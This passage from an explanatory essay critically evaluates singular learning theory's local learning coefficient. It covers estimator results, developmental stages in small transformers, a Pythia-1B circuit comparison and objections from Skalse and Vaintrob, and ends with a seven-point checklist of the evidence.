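The method gave accurate values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. When Lau and colleagues applied it to ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so the estimates are only meaningful for comparing similar networks. There is also a simple rival explanation. Higher learning rates and smaller batches are already known to lead to flatter regions, where the loss rises less, so the estimate would be lower even if it measured only curvature.

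The result also depends on the size of the noise and the strength of the pull. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some very degenerate solutions, although λ cannot be negative. Researchers are still changing the method. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tries to remove the effect of noise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks, which takes far fewer samples.

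### Stages in small transformers

Researchers in *developmental interpretability* try to understand networks by studying when their internal structures form. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. They split training into stages at the points where λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

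| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Formed attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Formed *induction heads*, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages, and again the researchers found no significant change in the last one. Runs from other random starts divided into similar stages. In the second model, statistics based on curvature did not show the boundaries between stages clearly, which is evidence that the λ estimate provides information that those statistics don't.

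The matches are less impressive than they look because Hoogland and colleagues chose the measurements for each model after dividing its training into stages. Suppose they track ten unrelated changes, each equally likely to occur at any point on the time axis. A stage that covers a fifth of the axis has an 89% chance of containing at least one of them.

The estimated λ fell in some stages, whereas it rises in the standard example of a Bayesian switch. The formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays level, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account is an open problem. They also leave open whether changes in λ cause changes in structure. A later version of the paper replaces "drives" in the title with "and".

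### A test against a known circuit

Researchers have since estimated λ for language models with up to 9 billion weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that those studies had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. Ji and colleagues found one in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights and 154 saved training checkpoints. By disabling parts of the model and watching its predictions, they identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for closing nested brackets of several types. They did this before comparing the circuit with the geometry of the loss.

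In the final model, disabling components with higher λ estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

The results across training were weaker. Changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's importance with the median for the whole model, so most of it came from a shared trend. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit grew mainly by using already constrained directions more strongly.

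Ji and colleagues also found that the standard estimator moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the trained solution. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the result depend only on the pull. When they kept the weights where predictions stayed the same, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. In one setting, the next correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

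### Does λ explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why networks generalise. A low λ means that many weights give nearly the same function, but that function need not be simple.

A model with one weight, θ, shows the problem:

f(x) = x⁴ + θ³(1 − x⁴).

Every value of θ fits the single data point x = 1, f(x) = 1. At θ = 1 the function is the constant 1, with a λ of ½, and at θ = 0 it is x⁴, with a λ of 1/6. For inputs between −1 and 1, about 300 times as many values of θ give a function within 0.001 of x⁴ as within 0.001 of the constant. The theory correctly describes this learner's bias, but the bias is toward x⁴, the more complicated function.

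Skalse's own example was a polynomial with 15 weights, in which each coefficient is a separate weight or a product of separate weights. It works less well because the constant and x⁴ each require five coefficients to take specific values, so both have a λ of 2.5. The general objection does not depend on this example.

In the discussion under Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, largely accepted the objection. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He now sees the theory's main value in explaining phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training.

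Skalse prefers a simpler explanation. Random weights are far more likely to give simple functions than complex ones, and training behaves roughly like picking at random among the weights that fit the data. A commenter replied that this is close to the definition of λ, which also measures how common suitable weights are. Patrick Foré, in a published comment, went further, suggesting that Skalse's explanation could count as part of singular learning theory. A definition that broad would make the theory very hard to refute, because rival explanations would count as part of it.

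### Real training and finite data

Another common objection is that engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than by sampling from a posterior. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that Bayesian learning is currently the best-understood way to train singular models. Skalse does not think the difference matters much, because experiments have found the two methods to be similar. But in the toy model, the Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon did not appear in training, which is a reason for caution.

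In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to a different assumption. Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows without bound while the number of weights stays fixed. For a large network, the amount of data needed to make the formula accurate could be enormous.

For example, if a weight's loss is w⁴, its λ is ¼. If a slight imperfection changes the loss to w⁴ + 0.001w², the exact λ is ½. But with n examples, we can only detect differences in loss of about 1/n or more, so the exact λ is wrong for datasets smaller than about a million examples, where the weight still behaves as if λ were ¼.

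Vaintrob argues that real networks have many directions of this kind, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that do not. The measurements on Pythia-1B fit this view. In theory, the estimate should level off at λ as the sampler's temperature falls, but over the coldest part of the range Ji and colleagues studied, lowering the temperature a hundredfold raised the estimate about fifteenfold. Vaintrob still values the experiments, but regards them as measurements of free energy and related quantities that do not depend on Watanabe's limit.

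### The seven checks

The claim that matters most for developmental interpretability is that changes in λ show when a network forms new internal structure. The separate claim about the Bayesian switch in the toy model has a better record.

1. **Is it measurable?** Both claims pass. Researchers can estimate λ and compare it with changes in the network, although they can confirm the estimate only where the exact value is known.
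2. **Does it survive a new estimator?** The claim about structure fails in Pythia-1B. The standard estimator tracked when the model learned how far back the last open bracket was, but none of the measurements confined to the trained solution did. The stage boundaries in small transformers are untested. Researchers could re-estimate λ on the same checkpoints with several temperatures and strengths of pull, and see whether the boundaries stay at the same steps.
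3. **Did the theorists state the result first?** The toy model passes, with some doubt about the constant. The developmental stages fail, because researchers looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries. In a better test, one team would publish boundaries for a new training run, and another team that had not seen them would date the changes in structure.
4. **Do the assumptions hold in the regime of interest?** They held well enough in the toy model at about 600 examples. Pythia-1B fails this check, because the estimate did not settle at a value that could be called λ.
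5. **Does it beat a simple rival?** The claim about structure fails in Pythia-1B, where curvature explained nearly everything the local estimate measured. The small regression transformer is a point in its favour, but the curvature statistics there may have been too crude. Ji and colleagues' count of constrained directions uses only curvature, so applying it to that transformer would be a fairer comparison.
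6. **Does altering the cause alter the effect?** This is untested. *Patterning* (2026) comes closest, by choosing training data to target the λ of particular solutions, but new data can change much else besides λ. A cleaner experiment would take two solutions with equal loss and rewrite the weights of one part of the network, for instance by replacing a weight with its cube. This can change the λ of one solution without changing which functions the network can compute. If the theory is right, Bayesian sampling should shift towards the solution with the lower λ. Running gradient descent on the same networks, from starting points that compute the same functions, would show whether ordinary training shifts too.
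7. **Do the theorists state the limits?** They pass on the whole. Watanabe's theorems list their conditions, and Hoogland and colleagues say that their stages may not be universal. Murfet conceded that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory explained more than it does. The most important missing limit is how many examples a given network needs before the free energy formula becomes accurate. Chen and colleagues had to settle that by experiment even for a network with two hidden neurons.
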